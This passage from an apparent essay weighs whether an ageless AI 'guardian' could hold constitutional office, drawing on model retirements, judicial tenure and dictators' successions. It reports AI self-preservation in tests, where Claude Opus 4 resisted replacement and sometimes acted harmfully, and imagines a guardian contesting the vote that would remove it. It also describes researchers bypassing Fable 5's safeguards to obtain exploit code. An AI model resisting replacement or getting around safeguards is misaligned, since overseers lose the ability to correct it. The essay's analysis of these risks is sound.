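If the operators never let the guardian change, its values cannot drift, but it becomes less suited to the world as the world changes. A model's training data end at a cut-off date. A model with a cut-off in 2021 would treat *Roe v. Wade* as good law, although the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. If the cut-off were in early 2025, the training data would contain no example of a government presenting an AI system as a minister, as Albania's did that September.

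In the state courts that Ash and MacLeod studied, the median delay between a decision and a later citation to it was ten years. If that pattern is typical, about half the citations in today's judgments are to cases less than ten years old. A model whose training data ended a decade ago would have been trained on none of those cases. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from cases decided between 1947 and 1994, and constitutional courts may rely more on older decisions.

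An operator could give the guardian new decisions to read, as a clerk does for a judge. These would supply missing facts, but the model would still interpret the decisions using assumptions from its training data, and it might miss a familiar word's new legal meaning.

A frozen model can also become less safe without changing. Suppose somebody discovers that a certain odd phrase in a legal brief makes the guardian rule for whoever filed it. The flaw was there from the start, but now people can exploit it in every exact copy of the model. Developers already allow for something like this when they retire models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it.

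### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill overstates the importance of immortality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He writes that software is also immortal, "and yet its values often change, and it consistently rots".

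Programmers say that software rots when it stops working properly even though nobody has altered it, usually because something it depends on has changed. This can happen to programs that use an AI model. They usually reach the model through its developer's API, a set of rules for sending requests and receiving answers. For years, programs could set a "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed that setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and its *Model deprecations* warns that requests using the setting under that version return an error. OpenAI planned to close, on 30 November, its store of reusable prompts, where developers kept instructions for its models. A program that relied on either feature would have failed without repairs, even if the model's weights were intact.

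In this kind of rot, the program stays the same but no longer fits the systems around it. An old program will run as it always did if someone preserves the old computer and everything else it needs. But a guardian would have to read evidence from modern systems and send its rulings to other machines, so engineers would have to keep repairing its connections forever. With each repair, they could change how it behaves, by accident or on purpose.

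Hanson is right that living for ever does not keep anyone's values stable. His stronger claim is that there are good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would form a separate module unaffected by learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who wrote a year later, accept that values may not be separate in this way. Their case for stability rests on resets, testing and supervision, which could work even if values and knowledge are mixed together. Hanson's examples are less of a problem for those methods, because no firm or nation can bring back its founders to check on their successors. But the methods depend on people or machines continuing to use them properly, and institutions change how they follow their own rules.

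### Three ways a model can end

Unlike a judge's death, the end of a model may be reversible. An operator can stop offering a model but keep the weights, and later offer it again. Deleting every copy of the weights is permanent. If the weights survive but people lose the hardware, software or knowledge needed to run them, the model is gone unless somebody can rebuild what is missing.

Developers routinely take models out of service, but at least one, Anthropic, has promised to keep their weights. The promise, made in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), covers every model released to the public and models used heavily inside the company, and lasts for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company says it cannot keep every old model in service because the cost and complexity rise roughly in line with the number of models. It also interviews models before retiring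 them and records their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them.

The first model to go through this process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic formally retired on 5 January 2026. It remained available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service and, on request, to developers. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter after the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic is not committing to do the same for every model. Claude Opus 3's retirement resembled senior status for a federal judge, with a lighter workload and a successor already in place.

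A promise to preserve a model's weights for as long as the company exists is much weaker than the protection MacAskill's guardian would need. The promise is voluntary and does not cover the means to run the weights. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the commitment as a precedent, but argues that the case for it as a direct benefit to digital minds is weaker than it first appears.

One reason Anthropic gives for the policy is that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if its successor would not share its values. A strategic judge likewise stays on to avoid being replaced by someone with different values. The model strongly preferred ethical means, such as making its case, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic designed these scenarios to provoke such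 behaviour, so they do not show how often it would occur in practice, but they suggest that an AI guardian might care who replaced it.

### How long models stay in service

Most model names include the version's date, and developers publish the dates on which their models retire. The time between the two dates is roughly the version's service life. Anthropic lists 11 versions with a full date in the name and a fixed retirement date. They last between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. This fits Anthropic's advice to users in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which says the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will retire, which Anthropic makes at least 60 days ahead.

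OpenAI has kept some older models for longer. The table combines its current list with an earlier version, *Deprecations*, from August 2026. The dates are for the developers' own APIs, and some are in the future.

| Model version | Date of version | End of service | Approximate service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
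| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

These figures leave out models that have no retirement date yet, some of which may last longer. The date in a model's name can also be slightly earlier than its release. But the gap between models and judges is too large for these details to matter. The nine justices appointed since 1970 who had left by 2020 served about 26 years on average. At 14 months each, more than 20 successive model versions would be released and retired in that time.

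Today's models stay in service for much less time than judges, though their weights do not wear out. Companies retire them because better models arrive and old ones take up computing capacity. A government that valued continuity might keep its guardian in service for far longer, so these figures, which reflect the choices of commercial developers, do not show how long a guardian would last.

### The gradual withdrawal of GPT-4o

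GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to say when a model has ended. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when launching GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it after users complained. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. According to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o.

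After that, business customers could still use the model in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers also had access to it through the API. OpenAI scheduled the first API version to shut down on 23 October 2026 and the last two main text versions on 14 January 2027. The company says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

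OpenAI defines a shutdown as when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API. This definition doesn't cover what happens to the model's weights, which some users want. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that a GPT-4o supporter posted on 7 October. It asks OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods. The supporter complained that OpenAI considered the model outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock up for ever.

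A model's incomplete retirement is mostly an inconvenience for a chat service, but it could be dangerous for a constitutional office. Unlike a dead judge, a guardian that a government had withdrawn could still dispute its successor's title if copies kept running elsewhere. The two versions could issue conflicting rulings, and each could have supporters who considered it the legitimate one.

### Frozen, updated or replaced

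A government could try to keep one guardian forever without changing its weights. It could also update the guardian in place, changing the weights while the guardian keeps its name and office. Or it could replace the guardian from time to time, announcing that one version's service will end and installing another.

| | Frozen | Updated in place | Replaced outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with current law | Gets worse unless someone supplies new information | Can keep up | Good at first, then gets worse |
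| Main risk to its values | Applying old ideas badly to new cases | Gradual change that nobody notices | A successor with different values |
| When a newly found flaw ends | Never, unless other software can block it | At the next update | At the next replacement |
| Visible vacancy | No | No | Yes |

A guardian with frozen weights is the closest to an immortal judge, and the easiest to check, since engineers can test the same weights repeatedly. Its rulings on familiar questions would be very predictable, but on unfamiliar ones people would increasingly depend on whoever explained the modern world to it.

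Updating the model in place deals with that problem and is the most convenient option for everyone who uses the guardian. But the guardian's values may then change over time, so it loses the feature that made a model seem different from a judge. Replacing the model outright involves just as much change, but the change happens on a known date, so people can compare the two versions and argue about the choice.

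In MacAskill's scheme, a frozen original checks updated versions. This protects against gradual drift, but it gives the original the final say in disputes about conditions that arose after it was frozen. If the operators instead let the working version overrule the original, the check can no longer prevent drift.

### When an update is a new appointment

An AI model can be replaced under the same name, which makes the change easier to miss than a judge's departure. OpenAI, for example, lets developers request a model by a general name that points to a particular version. Its list of past retirements shows that "gpt-4-turbo-preview" pointed to a version from January 2024. Whoever controls such a name can point it to different weights, and users may notice only that the answers differ.

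An AI model can be replaced without a vacancy, even when the replacement is announced. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued with GPT-5.2. A company can also quietly change its choice of successor before it withdraws the old model. In August 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol as its recommended replacement for developers using GPT-5, but by mid-November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

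Not every update should count as a new appointment. Correcting the date of a statute in the guardian's instructions is more like giving a judge a new edition of the law. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) offers one way to tell the difference, by treating an AI's identity as a pattern of information that can survive to a greater or lesser degree. An update that adds abilities while preserving the system's character and memories is continuous growth, whereas Hendrycks describes one that overwrites its character or wipes its long-term memory as "destruction followed by replacement".

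Hendrycks makes this precise by treating the pattern as a set of separate pieces of information. Another system's connection to the original depends on how many of those pieces it has, and a piece counts for less if many other systems have it too. Private memories therefore count for much more than general knowledge of English. He designed this measure to work out what an AI has reason to care about. It suits a public office less well, because a guardian could keep every memory of its past cases and still decide the next one differently.

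People who live under a guardian care mainly about how it rules, so a better test is to give the old and new versions the same disputed cases and count how often their rulings differ. Including easy cases can make a large change look like a minor update. If the two versions agree on all of 9,900 easy questions but disagree on 40 of 100 hard ones, they agree on 99.6 per cent of all the questions but only 60 per cent of the hard ones. By comparison, Anthony Kennedy and Neil Gorsuch, two different justices, fully agreed in 52 per cent of divided cases in Kennedy's last term.

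When engineers retrain a guardian, somebody outside the office chooses what it will learn and which version to install, which is much closer to choosing a new judge than to a judge changing position. Judges such as David Souter also change their views without the Senate having to confirm them again, but they do so after hearing arguments and usually have to defend the change in a published opinion. No official can adjust a judge's mind directly. A guardian that learned only from its own cases would be closer to Souter, unless somebody chose those cases to steer it.

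Small updates can also add up to a new appointment, even if each one looks minor. Suppose engineers update a guardian every month, and each update changes the result in a random two per cent of disputed cases. After *n* updates, the share of those cases that no update has affected is 0.98^*n*, which falls to about 50 per cent after 34 updates, or less than three years. Anyone who compared each version only with the one before would find 98 per cent agreement every time. To see the full change, they would have to compare the latest version with the one the government first installed, which they can do only if somebody has kept the original weights and can still run them.

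## What is lost and gained when a guardian never dies

An AI guardian would start out with whatever values its makers gave it, and if nothing ever removed it, those values could govern people born centuries later. A judge's values can only last in office as long as the judge does. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of any set of values or power structure. The argument behind this phrase has three premises and a conclusion:

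1. People who hold office seldom change their core views.
2. Death removes them, however powerful they are.
3. Their successors have different views.
4. Death therefore limits how long any one set of values can rule.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply this reasoning to governments in *AGI and Lock-in*. When an authoritarian leader dies, the next one may want to run things differently, and in a democracy the public's views shift as one generation replaces another. They list four things that have made states unstable: ageing and death, foreign intervention, internal rebellion, and new technologies that favour new values. They say it is unclear how much difference death makes in practice.

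### Whether office-holders change their minds

MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science usually advances because older scientists die and newer ones with better views replace them. He suggests that moral progress may work the same way.

The Supreme Court's decisions on sodomy laws fit this pattern. Five justices upheld Georgia's law in *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 1986, and five justices overruled that decision in *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003. Four of the five who overruled it had joined the Court since 1986, and the fifth, John Paul Stevens, had dissented in *Bowers*. William Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor, who remained from the 1986 majority, did not vote to overrule it, although O'Connor agreed on other grounds that the Texas law was invalid. The Court changed its position because its members changed. But the other three members of the 1986 majority had left by retiring,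 so the change did not require anyone to die in office.

Some judges change their minds, as David Souter did. Lewis Powell said after he retired that he had probably made a mistake in *Bowers*. The first premise describes a tendency, and a few converts can matter a lot on a court of nine.

People may also hold different views for years without acting on them. Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), an interview with the scholar Joseph Torigian, describes how Chinese Communist Party leaders after the Cultural Revolution, including Mao Zedong's chosen successor Hua Guofeng, broadly agreed that they had to change things drastically to save the revolution. Mao's death may have mattered mainly because it freed officials who had already served under him to act.

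Something similar seems to happen in science. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested Planck's idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared life-science fields whose leading researcher had died early with similar fields whose leader had not. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published more. The outsiders' papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive.

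This finding applies only partly to courts, because a judge's opinions stay binding after the judge dies, whereas a leading scientist can discourage rivals but has no power to overrule them. It applies more directly to MacAskill's scheme, in which engineers reload the original guardian to check its successors, which would be like bringing a dead scientist back to review every new paper in the field. Taking the guardian off daily work would not have the effect of a death if later versions still had to satisfy it.

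### How often death is what removes a ruler

Death eventually removes even the most powerful rulers, but most lose power in some other way first. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects a dictator's chance of losing power. He told 80,000 Hours (2018) that without ageing, dictators would rule about four years longer than their average of roughly 12. Relatively few die of natural causes, he said, because members of their inner circle usually remove them first. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the same estimate and described the published results as still forthcoming in 2023, so the estimate deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed finding.

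Other data suggest that dictators in general rule for less than 12 years on average. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die* that autocrats who died naturally in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. The overall average could be 12 only if more than half had died naturally in office, which contradicts Sandberg's description. His data probably cover a different group of rulers. If the average is nearer nine years, an extra four would lengthen the typical dictatorship by almost half instead of a third.

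An average can also hide the cases that matter most for entrenchment. If two dictators in every hundred ruled for 200 years longer and the other 98 gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years.

Death matters much more as a way of leaving office for rulers who have already lasted a long time. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common exit at 31 per cent, followed by revolts at 24 per cent. Coups removed only 10 per cent. Death accounted for 40 per cent of exits among long-serving personalist rulers, who keep power in their own hands instead of sharing it with a party or a junta. The share rose to 50 per cent among those who were also 65 or older.

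Soviet history shows the same pattern. Rivals forced out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine, but Joseph Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, who ruled longest, died in office.

The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018 if his efforts to extend his life had worked. Sandberg disagrees. The answer depends on how often an ageless ruler would lose power for reasons other than ageing. The table shows three possible annual rates, assuming for simplicity that each stays constant.

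| Basis for the rate | Yearly chance of losing power | Chance of lasting the 65 years from 1953 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's average dictator, who would rule for 16 years without ageing | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Personalist rulers aged 65 or older with at least 20 years in power | 3.1% | 13% |
| The rate that Caplan's estimate requires | 0.34% | 80% |

The middle row is a rough calculation from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures. Those rulers held power for 36 years on average, or 16 years beyond their twentieth, so about one in 16 left each year after that point. Half of those exits were not deaths. Stalin may have been more secure than most of these rulers, but Caplan's estimate seems too confident because it implies that he was about nine times as hard to remove.

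A Supreme Court justice is much safer than any of these dictators. Nearly all turnover on the Court comes from death, illness and retirement, and ageing causes most of it. Eliminating ageing would therefore lengthen a justice's tenure far more than a dictator's, and Sandberg's four years would be far too low an estimate for a court.

Sandberg's estimate is even less reassuring about an AI guardian. Dictators fall because the people around them have weapons and ambitions of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that coups need soldiers or security forces to take part or stand aside. If AI systems built to serve the regime did those jobs, this kind of coup would be impossible.

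Longer human lives may already be having a small effect of this kind. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the stable figure to democratic institutions, which replace leaders regularly. The rise among dictators may be due to medical advances, or dictators may simply have become better at holding on to power.

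### Whether successors differ

Caplan believes that totalitarian regimes often soften after a leader dies. In a post for Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his wider claim that totalitarian regimes have ended either through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed the system, as Khrushchev did. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

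He also suggests that successors differ because a totalitarian state that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about them, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. New judges likewise grow up in a changing society and bring some of its views to the court. An AI guardian's successor would learn about the world from training data that somebody selected, so it might differ only as much as that person allowed.

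Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) is a serious challenge to Caplan. The paper examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and concluded that a dictator's death seldom leads to regime change.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
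| A coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

About ten of the 79 regimes collapsed within a year of the ruler's death. New dictatorships replaced roughly seven and democracies three. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that most regimes survive because the remaining elite had chosen to support the dead ruler and usually want to protect their privileges, so they unite behind a new leader.

Comparing rulers' deaths with other exits from power makes death seem to matter less than it does. Many of those other exits were coups or revolts, led by people who often wanted to overthrow the regime. A better comparison would be with similar regimes whose rulers lived on, since that is what would happen if nobody aged.

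A regime can also survive while its conduct changes. The Communist Party stayed in power after both Stalin and Mao, so Caplan's two main examples would count as continuity in this research. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in a 2022 article that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader goes, especially one who had ruled for at least 20 years. Some of this easing may be a return to normal, because repression usually increases towards the end of a long rule.

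Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken provide stronger evidence that individual leaders matter. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), they compared countries' economic growth before and after leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. The economy rarely determines when such deaths happen, so a consistent shift in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found such shifts, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

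Growth can rise or fall after a leader dies, and it is a more direct measure of how well a country is run than of what its rulers believe. Jones and Olken's result about constraints is still useful here. Replacing one of nine justices often changes little. A lone guardian whose rulings machines enforced automatically would be much more like an autocrat, so who or what replaced it would matter a great deal.

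Successors usually come from a small pool. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 non-monarchic autocrats since the Second World War. If the ruler had risen through a party, the successor usually came from the same party. Where no party had chosen a ruler before, the elite tended to accept the ruler's son. Supreme Court justices who retire under a friendly President try to narrow the pool in much the same way.

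Successors can also change things for the worse. Khrushchev's liberalisation ended under Brezhnev and returned only under Gorbachev. In other countries, death ended the careers of both reformers and hardliners, so there is no guarantee that a successor will have better values.

### How long a set of values can last

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Death limits how long a person can rule, but values can pass from one person to the next. Let *T* be the average time each person holds an office, and let *d* be the chance that a successor rejects the core values of the one before. If *d* is the same at every handover, the values last on average for

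*T* / *d*

If each holder of a seat serves 26 years, roughly as long as recent justices have, and one successor in five rejects the previous holder's core values, those values last 130 years on average. If only one in 20 does, they last 520 years. Mortality guarantees handovers, but it does not determine *d*, the chance that a successor rejects the previous holder's values.

The same formula applies to AI models. Frequent replacement does little to prevent entrenchment when whoever chooses the replacement wants nothing to change. Commercial versions stay in service for about 14 months, but if a developer trained every new version to keep the old one's values and succeeded 99 times out of 100, those values would last about 117 years on average, nearly as long as in the first example.

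MacAskill argues that even if everyone still died, people who could design the minds of the next generation could pass on their own values exactly. In the formula, *d* would be close to zero. He thinks this could entrench the moral views of one period even without a dictator, because each generation would shape the next to agree with it.

An ageless guardian has no built-in handover, so its owners would lose regular opportunities for change, though some other process could create them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg suggested a similar process for people. He worried more about ageless professors than about ageless dictators, and thought the remedy was to limit how long anyone could keep a job.

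### What an ageless guardian could protect

Many people would welcome a guardian that never died if it protected rights they cared about. The timing of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death helped end the constitutional right to abortion. Opponents of abortion were pleased with the result, but the next badly timed death could remove a protection they value. With an ageless guardian, nobody's rights would depend on when a judge died. The public also wouldn't have to wait years for an incapacitated guardian to leave, as it did with Ward Hunt.

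Steady interpretation is valuable because people buy homes, sign contracts and start families expecting the law to stay roughly the same. Regular turnover might make a court reverse itself repeatedly, whereas a guardian that kept to one reading of the constitution would at least make the law more predictable.

Another possible benefit is that promises could last longer. Suppose a region agrees to disband its army in return for a constitutional guarantee of self-government. If each new set of judges has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning the guarantee, it has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five sets, so the region might reasonably keep its army. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could solve problems like this by jointly designing AI systems to enforce a compromise. MacAskill thinks that two countries might both benefit from a treaty enforced by AI, because it could spare them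 a war or a costly economic conflict. He adds that such treaties need not last indefinitely.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that some stability may be necessary to keep the future open. A free society that leaves everything open to change could eventually fall under a regime that allows none. Suppose this has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and is irreversible. The chance that the society is still free after *n* years is 0.999^*n*, which falls to one half after about 693 years. To be likely to stay free for much longer, it has to reduce the yearly risk, for example by making basic rights and fair elections very hard to abolish.

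The same reasoning applies to disasters that must not happen even once. A ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation has limited use if it lapses every few generations. This is probably the best argument for a very durable guardian, but it justifies protecting only a few rules, not giving one model final authority over the whole constitution.

### Errors that last as long as the guardian

The copies and checks that protect an AI guardian from damage would preserve its bad values and mistakes along with its good values. Its makers might give it the wrong goal, for example, or it might learn to misread an important clause.

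*Bowers* lasted 17 years, until enough of the justices who supported it had left. A guardian that made the same decision in 1986 and never changed would have decided *Lawrence* the same way in 2003, and would still do so today. Its copies would all agree with it, whereas a court of nine people usually includes someone who dissents and gives later judges an argument to take up.

A carefully tested guardian might make fewer mistakes than judges do, but it could still be more dangerous because its mistakes would be permanent. Suppose one judge in five has a seriously mistaken view of the constitution, and each successor's view is independent of the last. On average, a judge with such a view will hold a given seat 20 per cent of the time. A guardian might have only a 5 per cent chance of the same error, but if it did err, no successor would replace it.

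| | Successive judges | Ageless guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time under a serious error | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the first century or so is all under serious error | 0.16% | 5% |

The second row assumes four successive judges serving 26 years each, so the chance is 0.2 to the fourth power. The guardian is four times better on average but about 30 times more likely to get an entire century wrong. The invented figures probably understate the judges' risk, since Presidents often choose successors with similar views and the same mistake can pass from one judge to the next. Even so, someone who cares most about avoiding an endless disaster could reasonably prefer the judges.

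Long rule can also make an error harder to correct. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, personalist rulers surround themselves with flatterers, lose touch with the public and make mistakes. They also weaken the institutions that could replace them. When rulers left after at least 20 years in power, democracy followed within a year in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for those who had ruled for less time.

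An AI guardian might never weaken its rivals on purpose, as some rulers have. But if it settled every constitutional question for a century, lawyers and judges could lose the habit of deciding them. By the time the public discovered a serious error, few people might still have the experience to take over.

Hanson points out that immortal firms and software often change, so a guardian might not preserve its errors perfectly. But unplanned change is a poor way to correct mistakes, because it is just as likely to damage a good rule as to remove a bad one.

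### Stability with endorsed routes of change

A guardian could be open to change only in certain ways. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except through a few endorsed routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

Suppose a country's constitution allows voters to amend it by a two-thirds majority in a referendum. The table compares a guardian that resists every change with one that accepts changes made this way.

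| Attempted change | Guardian stable against everything | Guardian that accepts a valid vote |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker alters its weights | Operators restore the original | Operators restore the original |
| A President orders it to rule differently | It refuses | It refuses |
| Its values drift as it learns | Operators reset it | Operators reset it |
| Two-thirds of voters amend the constitution | It enforces the old text | It enforces the new text |
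| Two-thirds of voters choose to replace it | It stays | It gives up the office |

The two designs differ only in the last two rows. Adding an open way to change the guardian would therefore not make it any weaker against hackers or a would-be dictator, and would keep most of the benefits of agelessness. It would also let people correct an error without waiting for a breakdown.

Voters need to be able to replace the guardian as well as amend the constitution. A guardian with a faulty understanding of the constitution could misread even a clear amendment, and if voters tried again with different wording, the same guardian would interpret that too.

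If a guardian can be replaced by vote, somebody has to decide whether the vote was valid, and under most constitutions that job would fall to the guardian. A guardian that cared about staying in office would have a reason to find fault with the count, much as a judge ruling on their own impeachment would have a reason to acquit. A separate body could certify the vote, but then anyone who captured that body could remove the guardian.

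The vote also has to reflect what people independently want. MacAskill warns that citizens of a future dictatorship might sincerely support their leader because somebody had designed them to. Even an honestly counted referendum there would change nothing. In a less extreme case, a guardian that decided which speech the law protected could influence what voters heard about the guardian itself.

It is also difficult to decide how large a majority should be required to replace the guardian. If a bare majority is enough, the party that wins an election might be able to remove the guardian as soon as it blocks a popular but unconstitutional law. If the requirement is close to unanimity, replacement is almost impossible in practice. Even a sensible threshold favours whoever set up the guardian, because it stays in place by default. At US death rates for 2023, more than half of the men who were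 18 when a guardian took office would be dead 64 years later. By then, most voters would be living under a system they had never approved, and they would need a two-thirds majority to leave it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could at first aim to stay stable for only a few decades, then extend that period as its members learned more and became surer of their values. They present this partly as a reason lock-in could begin easily, since nobody would have to decide everything at the start. The same approach could make a guardian safer if each extension needed fresh approval, but if extensions were automatic, a country could end up with a permanent guardian that no one had voted for.

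Protecting a democratic way to change a guardian's values may require some of the same methods as locking in a particular set of values. Engineers would have to copy the guardian, test it for drift and defend it from interference. A government that controlled those methods could later remove the voters' power and keep everything else.

Citizens might not notice for a long time that they had lost the ability to change their constitution, because a constitution that has stayed the same for a century may also be one they are content with. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its definition of lock-in does not distinguish between a society whose values were fixed by a rash decision and a thoughtful society that is simply unlikely to change its mind. A regular vote on whether to keep the guardian would use the procedure for replacing it, but only a vote to replace it would prove that the procedure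 still worked.

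## Who would decide when a guardian model is replaced

Replacing a guardian by referendum would be slow and very public. A developer, a government or a committee could do it much faster, and whoever had that power would also choose the date.

### How control over timing moves

Death, illness or other outside pressure caused nearly half of the Supreme Court departures that Chabot studied. An AI guardian would not die or fall ill, so nearly every replacement would result from a decision, usually by someone outside the office. The power to time a vacancy, which now belongs mainly to the judge, would pass to whoever controls replacement.

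An outsider can use this power more freely than a judge, who has to give up the job to use it. In the earlier example, leaving was worthwhile for a 76-year-old judge only if he would give up more than ten years in office for a like-minded successor. A government that replaces a guardian stays in office. Suppose the replacement raises its chance of a like-minded guardian by the same 53 percentage points, and the expense and trouble of switching models matter as much to it as losing three months in power. Replacing the guardian is then worthwhile if the government would give up more than 0.25 / 0.53 years in power, or just under six months, for a like-minded guardian.

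An outsider who can replace a guardian at will could also do so because of a particular case, installing a different version before the guardian rules or suspending it until the ruling no longer matters. A President who expects to lose in the Supreme Court cannot create a vacancy the week before the ruling. Hamilton defended permanent tenure because it protects judges from this kind of pressure, and a guardian that can be replaced at will lacks that protection even if it could last for centuries.

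A law could set the date for replacing a guardian model before anyone knows which party that date will favour. The people who write the law would still choose the date, but they could not easily pick one to suit themselves.

### Failures and bankruptcies

Some guardians would stop working on a date nobody chose. Software could fail, attackers could disable the machines, or the company that supplied the model could go bankrupt.

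If a guardian model failed, somebody would have to choose between restoring it and installing a new one, unless the failure had destroyed every copy of the weights or the means to run them. A government that liked the guardian's rulings would probably restore it, while one that disliked them could use the failure as a chance to replace it.

The same is true when a researcher discovers a flaw. Nobody chooses when that happens, but someone then decides whether to work around the flaw, retrain the model or replace it, and how quickly.

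A supplier's collapse could be more disruptive, since its promise to keep a model's weights may lapse when the company fails. A government with its own copy could keep using the guardian if it had engineers who could maintain the connections to other systems. Without a copy, it would depend on whoever took over the supplier's assets.

An owner could also deliberately let a guardian fail. A government with no power to dismiss it might stop paying for repairs, much as the Senate kept Antonin Scalia's seat empty by doing nothing. Citizens might find it hard to tell neglect from bad luck. A guardian could stop working at a time nobody chose, but people would nearly always decide whether that ended its service.

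### Notice periods and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers normally choose when to retire their models. They give customers notice, at least 60 days at Anthropic and normally six months at OpenAI, though a government can act much faster. Customers can use the notice period to test a successor, but they have no vote on the date.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after receiving a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).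 The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

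This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. But the order of events is clear enough to show what a similar directive could do to a guardian. The government took a model out of service within hours, without a hearing and without naming a successor. Nineteen days is a short interruption for a commercial product, but a government that suspended its guardian for that long could use the time to hold a disputed election or arrest its opponents.

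Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, which blocks more harmless requests than before. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests the classifier blocks, and Anthropic tells users when this happens. A similar filter on a guardian could send certain kinds of cases to a different model, so whoever controlled the filter could partly replace the guardian while it remained in office.

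Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. But it said this power should rest on a transparent and fair process set out in law, and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The same objection would be stronger for a guardian, because a government could invent a security concern to escape a ruling.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

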